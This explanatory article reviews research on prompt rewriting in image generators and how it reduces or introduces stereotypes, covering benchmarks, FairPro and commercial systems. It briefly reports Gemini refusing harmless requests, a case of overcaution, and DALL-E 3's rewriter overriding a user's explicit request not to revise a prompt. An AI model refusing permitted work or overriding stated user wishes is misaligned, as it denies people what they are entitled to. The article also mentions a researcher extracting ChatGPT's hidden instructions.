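Rewriting also changed the surroundings more than the people. "A musician" still produced a Black man with a guitar, now at a public concert instead of in a studio, and the dietitians were still all women. GPT-4o both wrote the new prompts and scored the pictures, so it could have missed the same stereotypes in both steps. Two of the researchers checked a sample of its labels and found about 88% of them correct.

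In interviews with 17 people, Barve and colleagues found that participants wanted diversity but often thought the stereotyped pictures were closer to what they had imagined. One participant said the original pictures of "a beautiful person" matched expectations, but preferred the more varied set after seeing it. People's first reactions may therefore be a poor guide to which version they would choose.

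A fixed instruction to be diverse takes less work than a tailored rewrite, but its results are much less predictable. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) compared plain prompts for five jobs with prompts that also asked for diversity. Their pilot used about 500 pictures, and each percentage below is based on at most ten of them. The race figures exclude people the raters placed outside the three groups.

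| Model and job | Women, plain | Women, diversity requested | Asian/Black/white, plain | Asian/Black/white, diversity requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, chief executive | 70% | 100% | 80/10/10% | 40/20/40% |
| Grok 2, software engineer | 0% | 100% | 10/0/90% | 60/40/0% |
| Imagen 4, nurse | 100% | 40% | 100/0/0% | 60/40/0% |
| SDXL Turbo, nurse | 100% | 100% | 0/0/100% | 0/100/0% |
| FLUX.1-dev, nurse | 100% | 100% | 10/0/90% | 17/0/83% |

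Imagen 4's nurses became more varied, while FLUX.1-dev's hardly changed. SDXL Turbo replaced ten white nurses with Black ones, and Grok 2 replaced its male software engineers with women. Raza and colleagues call such swings overcorrection. An average could easily hide these swings, because a model that drew only women as engineers and only men as nurses would look balanced overall.

### Knowing which stereotype to avoid

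Dai and colleagues used their benchmark, *IMPLICIT-Bench*, to test how much prompt rewriting improves when the rewriter is given the stereotype. A language model rewrote each neutral prompt to make the picture less stereotypical, and Qwen-Image generated an image from the new prompt. In some runs, the language model also received the benchmark's record of the stereotype, such as the assumption that movers are men.

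The researchers scored each set of pictures with

*S* = 100 × average of *Y*(1 − *b*/5)

where *b* is the strength of the stereotype from 0 to 5, and *Y* is 1 if the picture still matches the neutral prompt and 0 if it doesn't. A matching picture with a stereotype score of 4 earns 20 points. A picture of a different scene earns nothing, so a method can't succeed by changing the subject.

The last row of the table shows embedding steering, which leaves the prompt unchanged and adjusts the numbers that the text encoder produces. For the mover, Dai and colleagues encoded one prompt that specified a woman and one that specified a man, subtracted the second encoding from the first, and added twice the difference to the encoding of the neutral prompt.

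| Method | Stereotype score | Matches the prompt | *S* | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.39 | 87.5% | 27.4 | – |
| Rewriting, stereotype not given | 3.01 | 76.4% | 26.6 | −0.8 |
| Rewriting, stereotype looked up in the collection | 2.85 | 77.1% | 30.3 | +2.9 |
| Rewriting, looked up with the right entry removed | 2.97 | 73.9% | 26.2 | −1.2 |
| Rewriting, right stereotype given | 2.60 | 80.4% | 36.0 | +8.6 |
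| Steering, right stereotype given | 1.99 | 67.5% | 36.9 | +9.5 |

When the rewriter was not given the stereotype, it expanded "A mover helping with relocation" by making the mover "professional" and adding work clothes, but did not address gender. Given the stereotype, it added "regardless of gender", which addresses the right detail but still doesn't specify the mover's gender.

A real system would not be given the right stereotype and would have to work it out. Searching the collection found the right entry for only 40% of prompts, and no method gained more than 2.9 points that way. With the right entry removed, as if nobody had recorded the stereotype, every method did worse than leaving the prompt unchanged. For a prompt about an army commander, the search returned an entry about smart and scruffy clothes instead of the relevant stereotype that commanders are intimidating.

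Even the larger gains are uncertain, because the model that wrote the rewrites also scored the pictures. When another model rescored 297 of the scenes, the stereotypes were still weaker with the right entry, but no method significantly improved the combined score.

Peinl's experiment shows that a language model rewriting a prompt can fail to predict the image generator's bias. For "an emotional person", the generators drew mostly women, but the language models varied the emotion, age and ethnicity rather than the gender.

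Looking at what the generator draws may be more reliable. *POET* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes ten pictures from a prompt and searches for words that describe what they have in common. For "An ancient artist is composing a piece of work", the words included "experienced", "beard" and "writing", because the model kept drawing bearded old men at their manuscripts. A language model then writes variants of the prompt that change those details, for example by making the artist a young Egyptian woman.

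*MineTheGap* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write many specific versions of a prompt. It then looks for versions that no generated picture resembles, and for pictures that don't match any version. For "a photo of a nurse", three image models drew mostly women, as expected, but one of them also often put the nurses in masks.

Either method could supply the missing knowledge about a model's defaults, but both require generating a batch of pictures first. Neither paper tests its method on *IMPLICIT-Bench*, which would show whether the gain is closer to 9 points or to 3.

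### When to ask the user

Some gaps are better filled by the user. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) treats a question as worth asking if the answer is likely to improve the result:

value of a question = expected value of the best picture after the answer − expected value of the best picture now

Suppose the teacher prompt has a 70% chance of being about a death and a 30% chance of being about a football match. If the right picture is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, guessing "death" is worth 0.7 on average. Asking the user guarantees the right picture, so it adds 0.3, minus the effort of answering.

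Now suppose the wrong picture does harm and is worth −2. Guessing is then worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.1, and asking is worth 0.9. These invented numbers show why a system should ask more readily about sensitive details than about the colour of a chair.

Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small language model to ask such questions. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each, and rewarded the model for recovering them from a simulated user. Guessing without asking recovered 14.8% of the hidden details. The untrained model recovered 27.7% by asking, and the trained one 78.2%. When it couldn't ask, the trained model did no better than the untrained one, so the improvement came from better questions.

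The researchers then had 76 people try to recreate a photograph by writing a prompt and answering questions for as long as they liked. With the trained model, people answered 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9 and finished about a minute and a half sooner, although each question was longer. Their answers also increased the pictures' similarity to the photograph by 0.016 instead of 0.0085, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, but both gains were small.

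These people had the photograph in front of them, so they could answer any question by looking. Someone with only a vague idea for a picture may not know how far apart the teacher and the pupil should sit. The study also counted all hidden details equally, so it doesn't show whether the model would ask about the sensitive ones first.

*T2I-Copilot* (2025) combines questions with automatic rewriting. Given a prompt for an astronaut with a flag patch, it asks which country's flag the user wants. A "creativity level" setting controls how many other details it fills in on its own. A single setting is too crude for sensitive subjects, because a user may let the system invent a classroom but not a pupil's race.

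### Prose or named fields

Many rewriters produce a paragraph of prose. The instructions in *PromptEnhancer* (2025) call for a detailed caption that moves from a general overview to specific objects and ends with the style, with "rich and specific adjectives" throughout. *PromptSculptor* (2025) has a step that represents abstract ideas with concrete objects, which is the opposite of what VISTA-Guard does. This step could suit an advertisement, but for the teacher prompt it might turn "loss" into a wilted flower or an empty picture frame.

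Making a description longer doesn't reliably help. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*, gave five open models increasingly long descriptions of the same things, and every model produced worse pictures from the longest descriptions than from the shortest. This fits the VISTA-Guard result, because the extra words elaborated on the same content without adding information.

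Researchers at ByteDance got better results from descriptions in JSON, a text format that stores information in named fields, than from ordinary prose. Their descriptions have fields for the scene and lighting, each object's attributes and position, and the relations between objects. They trained Qwen-Image on these descriptions and trained a language model to write them. On GenEval2, a test of complex prompts, the system scored 72.5, while a version trained on the same images with prose descriptions scored 56.2. The image generator had been trained on this format, so pasting JSON into other models may not help. *Cosmos 3* (2026), from NVIDIA, also uses captions with fixed fields, partly so that annotators don't leave out important details.

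For sensitive subjects, a developer could add required fields for each person's age, clothing and relationship to the others. The language model rewriting the prompt then couldn't skip them, and a user could correct one without changing the rest. But a required field also encourages the model to invent details missing from the prompt. The fullest descriptions that Chen and colleagues used averaged 1,374 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a short prompt can't supply most of that detail. Their tests covered prompt fidelity and picture quality but not stereotypes.

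### Checking the picture and trying again

Automatic checking usually starts by turning the prompt into questions. *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation* (2026) instructs the rewriter to preserve every requested fact, then split the original prompt into at most ten yes/no questions about the image. *CRAFT* (2025) sends each question answered "no" back to a language model with the reviewer's explanation, and asks for a prompt that will change the answer to "yes".

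Both sets of questions check that something is present. For "birds like black arrows", a careless question would be "Are there black arrows?", and the system would keep revising the prompt until the image contained arrows. A constrained description needs some questions whose right answer is "no", such as "Are there any arrows in the sky?" or "Are the teacher and the pupil touching?" This wording also avoids negated questions, which model judges answer less reliably.

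A few attempts are usually enough. Chen and colleagues let their system revise its description after each failed check. Allowing up to four attempts raised the average score for the picture's structure from 7.60 to 8.21 out of 10, and allowing up to eight raised it only to 8.26. The system used 2.3 attempts on average. If the third picture still shows the teacher embracing the pupil, a fourth is unlikely to fix it, and the system should tell the user about the problem.

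### What rewriting costs

A rewriter can override what the user asked for, and this affects detailed prompts most. Peinl used five elaborate prompts from a site where people share their work, and the language models raised many objections to them, including one to a soldier having a gun. ChatGPT's version of another prompt emphasized birds so much that SDXL drew two people with birds' heads. Most of the historical prompts were handled correctly, but Mistral's rewrites specified women in three of its four pictures of a king of England.

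Rewriting can also change the number of people. Some rewriters turned "a photo of" one person into "a photo of a diverse group", which Peinl calls a shortcut. Barve and colleagues also saw groups replace individuals. Someone who needs a portrait can't use a group photo, even though the group may look balanced.

Rewriting can also reduce variety, because every detail it fixes is the same in every picture. The teacher description turns eight words into 79, and a hundred pictures made from it would all show a woman of 50 and a boy of 14 in a classroom. A new random draw for each picture would vary their race and gender but not the chairs or the tissues. Han and colleagues acknowledge the opposite problem, which is that automatically varying a prompt conflicts with following it faithfully and with the user's control.

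The generator may also ignore or garble the added text. When two rewriters added a prosthetic leg to a description of a ballet dancer, Flux drew it well, Stable Diffusion 3.5 left out the other leg, and SDXL drew two ordinary legs. Some of Peinl's rewritten prompts exceeded the 77-token limit of one part of the generator, so the end was lost. The same limit would probably cut the box of tissues and everything after it from the teacher description, including the boy's expression. The most important constraints should therefore come first.

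Rewriting also takes time. On Peinl's university system, generating four pictures took 14 seconds, and the language model took another 20 to analyse and rewrite the prompt. Smaller language models took less than a second, but the one Peinl tried failed to anticipate the stereotypes and kept adding "diverse representation" to prompts, even for a picture of one person.

Peinl suggests telling the language model to leave elaborate prompts unchanged. VISTA-Guard already has a similar rule for literal prompts. For stereotypes, a sensible version would let the rewriter fill in sensitive details the user left open, but never change any the user specified.

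## When the rewriting step adds the stereotype itself

The rewriters described so far had instructions to reduce stereotypes or to keep a comparison out of the picture. Commercial image systems mostly rewrite prompts to add detail, and some of that detail is stereotyped. When Urman and colleagues asked DALL-E 3 in Arabic for a person doing sports in Egypt, the revised prompt described someone running beside the Nile while "the historic pyramids loom in the background". DALL-E 3 also added the Sydney Opera House and a koala to a prompt for an Australian opposition politician.

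### What the rewriters add

Both prompts come from WORLDVIEW, a collection that Urman and colleagues built to study revised prompts separately from the resulting images. It has 280 short English descriptions of everyday situations, such as "a living room", on 14 topics that include housing, work, politics and religion. Each description also has 31 versions that name a place and use a language spoken there, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. Native speakers checked the translations. Including the originals, the collection contains 8,960 prompts in 15 languages.

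The researchers collected revised prompts from DALL-E 3 in January 2025, and from Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5 in spring 2026. About half of the GPT-Image-1.5 revisions were not in English, so the researchers translated them.

Their first measure, the contextual markedness score, shows how far naming a place moves the revised prompt away from the version with no place:

CMS = 1 − cos(*e*₀, *e*₁)

Here *e*₀ is the embedding of the revised prompt with no place, and *e*₁ is the embedding of the revised prompt that names one. The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, so a score of 0 means the encoder detects no difference in meaning.

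When a prompt names no place, the rewriters' text is closest to what they write about the United States, which had the lowest score in all three systems (0.21 to 0.31). The United Kingdom had the next lowest. Finland, with prompts written in Finnish, had the highest, at up to 0.47, and places in the Middle East and North Africa were close behind.

A high score isn't necessarily a fault, because a Finnish living room should differ from an American one. Some of the distance comes from chance, since a rewriter's wording varies from run to run. Language could also contribute, because the American and British prompts stayed in English, but it can't be the whole explanation, since Germany had the third-lowest score with prompts in German.

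The second measure, the cultural flattening score, tests whether a rewriter uses the same few words for a place whatever the topic. The researchers listed the words that each revision added and scored how distinctive each word was of one place. "Pyramid" scores highly for Egypt if the rewriter often adds it there and rarely elsewhere. They then averaged two shares:

CFS = (prevalence + spread) / 2

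Prevalence is the share of the vocabulary added for a place that is distinctive of that place. A word counts as distinctive if its score is in the top quarter for that system. Spread is the share of prompts that gained at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words.

Suppose 18% of the different words that a rewriter adds for Switzerland are distinctive (the prevalence), and at least one of the top ten appears in 252 of the 280 revised prompts, or 90% (the spread). The score is (0.18 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.54. Real scores for the Swiss and Nordic contexts were similar, with a prevalence of 15% to 22% and a spread of 77% to 96%, so the rewriter added words such as "snow" and "alpine" to prompts on almost any topic. For example, one revised prompt described a Finnish lawyer in front of "snow-dusted buildings".

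The table shows words that were among the ten most distinctive in all three systems.

| Place (language of the prompts) | Words on all three lists |
|---|---|
| Egypt (Arabic) | pyramid, palm, desert, galabeya (a long robe) |
| Saudi Arabia (Arabic) | desert, palm, thobe, abaya, Islamic |
| Finland (Finnish) | snow, snowy, winter, pine, forest, Nordic, Scandinavian |
| Switzerland (German) | Alps, Alpine, chalet, snow, lake, meadow |
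| United States (English) | suburban |

OpenAI and Google built these systems separately, so the overlap suggests that their language models learned similar associations from similar text. DALL-E 3's list for the United States also contains clichés, including "eagle", "picket" and "baseball", but the country had one of the lowest flattening scores.

The flattening score is an ordinary average, so Switzerland's high spread makes up for its low prevalence. Urman and colleagues write that they chose this average to penalise places that score high on one part and low on the other, but it does the reverse. A geometric mean would penalise that imbalance. It would give the Swiss example √(0.18 × 0.90) = 0.40, the same score as a place with 0.40 on both parts. The spread figure on its own is easier to interpret.

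The scores also don't show which words are stereotypes. The researchers judged that by reading the lists, and some of the words are ordinary. Finland has many pines, for example, but the problem is that they appear even in prompts about advertising and politics.

Rewriters also add details to prompts that name no place. Imagen 4's rewriter expanded the prompt "a couple" into a description of a man and a woman embracing on a beach at sunset. This description specified the couple's genders, pose and mood, so the image generator's own defaults did not determine them.

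### Whether the added words change the pictures

Depending on the system, 33% to 46% of the words that distinguished one place's pictures from another's were already distinctive in the revised prompts. This doesn't prove that the rewriter caused the stereotypes, since an image model might draw pyramids for Egypt even if the prompt didn't mention them.

To separate the two, Urman and colleagues gave original prompts and GPT-Image-1.5's revisions of them to two open models that have no rewriter, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev. They kept all other settings the same. A vision-language model then described every picture, and the researchers counted the words in its descriptions.

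| Place | Word in the description | Image model | Original prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | union (as in Union Jack) | FLUX.2-dev | 11.7% | 40.1% |
| United Kingdom | union (as in Union Jack) | SDXL Lightning | 2.2% | 18.2% |
| United Kingdom | rain | FLUX.2-dev | 0% | 8.8% |
| Australia | desert | FLUX.2-dev | 0% | 14.3% |
| United States | suburban | FLUX.2-dev | 1.8% | 12.9% |
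| India | kurta (a long shirt) | FLUX.2-dev | 7.8% | 16.7% |

Since only the prompt changed, the revision must have caused these differences. Markedness rose significantly in seven of the eight combinations of place and model, and flattening rose by about 16% on average in each model. (Some of the flattening scores for pictures are above 1, which an average of two shares can't be. The researchers probably added the two parts without halving the total, which wouldn't affect the percentage.)

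The exception was India in SDXL Lightning. The image models already drew bindis and other Indian markers without the rewriter, and revision added different ones, including marigolds, the Taj Mahal and rangoli (patterns made on the floor). The rewriter also seems to have replaced signs of poverty with festive imagery. "Unpaved" appeared in 6.7% of SDXL Lightning's descriptions with the original prompts and in none with the revised ones.

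The experiment covers four English-speaking contexts and a single rewriter, GPT-5.4 nano, a small language model that the researchers chose partly to save money. A larger model might add fewer clichés, or describe them more vividly. OpenAI doesn't use SDXL Lightning or FLUX.2-dev to generate images, so the size of the effect in its products could differ.

Urman and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Switzerland, comparing prompts in German, French or Italian with the same prompts in English, and then with GPT-Image-1.5's revisions of the English ones. Revision introduced lederhosen and fondue, while changing only the language introduced words such as "billboard" and "stovetop". The pictures from revised prompts were far from the baseline, at 0.78 in SDXL Lightning and 0.69 in FLUX.2-dev. In the main test, however, unrevised prompts already produced pictures with typical distances of 0.53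 to 0.78, so the lederhosen and fondue are better evidence of added stereotypes than the distances are.

### Systems with a language model inside

Some open image models use a language model with a system prompt as their text encoder instead of having a separate rewriter. Park and colleagues tested whether this setup makes the people in pictures more stereotyped.

Their benchmark, COMPBIAS, has 1,024 prompts at four levels of detail, with 256 at each level:

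- **Neutral:** "a botanist"
- **With one attribute:** "young botanist"
- **With an attribute and an activity:** "a young botanist is talking with friends"
- **Expanded:** a long description that a language model wrote from the neutral prompt

The bias score leaves out whatever attribute the prompt specifies, so for the young botanist it covers gender, ethnicity and appearance but not age. Park and colleagues ran the prompts on eight models, four with a language model as the encoder and four without. The group with a language model had more skewed pictures at every level. Two further judge models rescored six of the eight:

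| Model | Language model inside | Bias score (InternVL3) | Bias score (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | No | 0.823 | 0.808 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | No | 0.806 | 0.748 |
| FLUX.1-dev | No | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | No | 0.842 | 0.886 |
| SANA 1.5 | Yes | 0.862 | 0.859 |
| Qwen-Image | Yes | 0.867 | 0.897 |

The difference is fairly small, and with GPT-4o as the judge, FLUX.1 Kontext scored worse than SANA 1.5. The models also differ in their training images and developers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the language model.

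More detailed prompts produced more skew. For example, asking for a female civil engineer often produced white women with blonde hair. A rewriter can add such traits to the prompt itself. In the expanded prompts, a home health aide became "a professional woman in her late 40s", and a cab driver acquired "his weathered face". Each expanded prompt was used for all ten pictures of that job, so one gendered word could give all ten people the same gender. Results might vary more in a commercial system that rewrites the prompt for each request.

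Removing the models' own system prompts made gendered words much rarer in the text that the researchers decoded from the embeddings, even though the prompts look harmless. Qwen-Image is instructed to describe the "color, shape, size, texture, quantity, text, and spatial relationships" of what is in the picture, and FLUX.2 is instructed to give descriptions "without speculation". Park and colleagues take the drop in gendered words, together with the 64% match between decoded text and pictures, as a sign that the bias begins before image generation.

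The evidence that system prompts are the main cause of bias is weaker in the images themselves. Removing the system prompt lowered Qwen-Image's average bias score only from 0.902 to 0.890, and SANA 1.5's from 0.876 to 0.867. Most of the bias evidently has other sources, such as the language model's own associations or the captioned images used in training.

### A new instruction for each prompt

Park and colleagues also propose a remedy, FairPro, which replaces the fixed system prompt with one written for the request. It has two stages:

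*s*′ = *L*(*m*, *u*)  and  *e* = *f*(*u*; *s*′)

*L* is the language model already inside the image system. It receives the user's prompt *u* and fixed directions *m* to consider what stereotypes, cultural assumptions or lack of diversity the original system prompt might produce. It then writes a new system prompt, *s*′. The encoder *f* processes the unchanged *u* under *s*′, and the image generator works as before. For "a female data engineer", the aim is to vary age and ethnicity while keeping the engineer female.

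FairPro lowered the average bias score from 0.902 to 0.844 in Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.790 in SANA 1.5. Scores on GenEval, a general test of whether pictures match their prompts, fell by no more than 0.003. The extra step took about 1.6 seconds, which added 5% to the roughly 35 seconds Qwen-Image takes to make a picture and 23% to the roughly 7 seconds SANA 1.5 takes.

The pictures were still heavily skewed. On the usual version of this score, ten pictures showing nine men and one woman would score 0.85, and ten showing eight men and two women would score 0.72. Qwen-Image's gender score fell from 0.925 to 0.816, roughly from nine or ten people of the same gender out of ten to eight or nine. Its age score hardly changed.

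A comparison on the neutral prompts shows why the instruction has to fit the request:

| Method | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original system prompt | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| One fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| Rewriting the user's prompt | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

The fixed fairness instruction made the bias worse in both models. Rewriting the user's prompt had little effect, perhaps because the rewrites were vague. One rewrite turned "A doctor" into "A healthcare professional in diverse settings", which gives the generator no particular person to draw. FairPro did best in both models, although SANA 1.5's pictures matched the prompts slightly less closely than before.

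All the jobs in COMPBIAS exist today, so the benchmark can't show what FairPro would do with a prompt for a medieval king. FairPro instructs the language model to look for a lack of diversity but includes no warning about historical subjects.

### Diversity where history had fixed the answer

Google ran into that problem in February 2024, three weeks after its Gemini app began generating images of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that Gemini drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that it appeared to refuse requests for images of white people. Google stopped the app from generating images of people while it worked on a better version.

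Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because users all over the world ask for images of, for example, football players or someone walking a dog. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious over time and refused harmless requests. Raghavan wrote that anyone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for. An NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024) said that chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff the responses were "completely unacceptable" and promised changes, including better testing before launch.

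Raghavan's account doesn't say whether the tuning changed the image model, the language model or a hidden instruction. The case therefore shows how a general diversity rule can go wrong, but it doesn't prove that prompt revision was at fault. Historical scenes can also allow some variety. Some pictures of American soldiers in 1944 should show Black men, though the army kept most of them in separate units. A system needs to work out which people fit the scene and vary only among those.

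OpenAI has used a similar rule in written instructions. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that in December 2023 the researcher Derek Leben extracted instructions from ChatGPT telling it to specify people's gender and ancestry, and to give each ancestry "EQUAL probability". The line was gone a month later.

A year later, DALL-E 3's revisions could still look much the same. When Urman and colleagues sent it the prompt "a family" in January 2025, it described an East Asian mother, a Caucasian father, a Black teenage girl, a South Asian boy and a Middle Eastern toddler. Some families do look like this, but as a response to a two-word prompt, the description suggests that the rewriter assigned each person's ancestry separately, without regard to how they were related.

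### Why rewriting helps in some studies and harms in others

Language models that rewrote prompts made pictures of people at work much more varied in Peinl's experiment, but in WORLDVIEW they added a lot of snow to scenes of Finland. The models were given different rewriting tasks, so these results don't conflict.

| Job of the rewriter | Examples | What tends to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Enrich the prompt | Imagen 4's rewriter, SANA 1.5's system prompt | The language model fills the gaps with its own associations |
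| Diversify the people | Peinl's rewriters, FairPro, the rule extracted from ChatGPT | People vary more, sometimes against history or the relationships in the scene |
| Constrain the picture | VISTA-Guard | The generator draws fewer unwanted objects |

A rewriter that has to add detail to "a lawyer in Finland" must add something Finnish, and snow is an easy choice. The request to add detail doesn't rule this out. VISTA-Guard deals only with figures of speech, so it doesn't have to add such details.

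The studies also measured different things. Peinl counted women and non-white people, while Urman and colleagues mostly counted scenery, clothes and food. A system can improve on the first measure and still do badly on the second, as DALL-E 3 seems to have done by producing a carefully mixed family but also pyramids. Peinl's rewriters could also spread variety across four versions of each prompt, while Urman and colleagues mostly had one revision per prompt.

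Part of this explanation is an inference, because the companies don't publish their rewriters' full instructions. OpenAI says only that rewriting is for "improved performance", and Google Cloud says it adds detail to get better pictures. A direct test would give the same language model all three jobs on the same prompts. WORLDVIEW would suit this test well, since programmers can already choose which language model revises prompts for OpenAI's image models.

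### Who can see the revision and switch it off

A user who asked for a runner in Egypt and got pyramids can't tell whether the rewriter or the image model added them. If the user could see the revised prompt, they could check whether it mentions pyramids, delete that sentence if it does, and try again.

Quality and safety are both reasons for developers to keep control of the rewriting step. Google Cloud warns that switching off its rewriter may make pictures worse and less like the prompt. Microsoft says its revision step steers DALL-E 3 away from public figures, copyrighted characters and sexual or violent content. A complete off switch would remove that protection, but that doesn't justify hiding the rewritten prompt or adding details such as a koala. Developers could stop such additions without changing the safety rules.

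Automatic revision can also hinder people who know what they want. Popular AI describes a study in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce target images by writing prompts. Revision cut DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 by 58%. Copying a target requires unusual precision, so revision may hinder people with a vague idea much less, or even help them. A user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission* added "Do not revise my prompt", but the system still revised it.

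Developers differ a good deal in what they disclose to programmers. Venice, a smaller AI service, returns the rewritten prompt only when it has used one, so a programmer can also tell when nothing changed. The table compares Venice with four larger companies.

| Service | Can programmers see the revised prompt? | Can they switch revision off? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's image tool | Yes | The guide describes no switch |
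| Microsoft's DALL-E 3 service | Yes | No |
| Google's Imagen | Only if the original has fewer than 30 words | Yes |
| xAI's image system | No, the field has come back empty since about March 2026 | Not stated |
| Venice | Yes | Yes, for image edits |

OpenAI's *Image generation* says programmers can also send the prompt directly to the image model instead of through a chat model. This may avoid the chat model's revision, although the image model could still expand the prompt internally.

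Google's Media Studio, a website for developers, offers a better design for people who don't write code. The user clicks a button to rewrite the prompt, then reads the result and edits it if necessary before inserting it. A consumer app could offer this review for sensitive requests and rewrite the rest automatically, since few people want to approve every rewrite.

A user who sees only one revised prompt wouldn't notice flattening, however, because snow behind a single Finnish lawyer looks reasonable. Researchers need to see many revised prompts, and they can lose access to them. Urman and colleagues had planned to include xAI's system but dropped it when it stopped returning revised prompts.

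The systems they did test are also being withdrawn. OpenAI's *Deprecations* set DALL-E 3's removal from its API for May 2026, and OpenAI scheduled GPT-Image-1.5's for 1 December. Google's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* gave 17 August as the earliest shutdown date for every Imagen model. It recommends replacing the standard Imagen 4 with Nano Banana 2, with the "thinking" level set to high. A model that plans the picture in its own reasoning could add the pyramids at that stage, and switching off a separate rewriter would not remove them.
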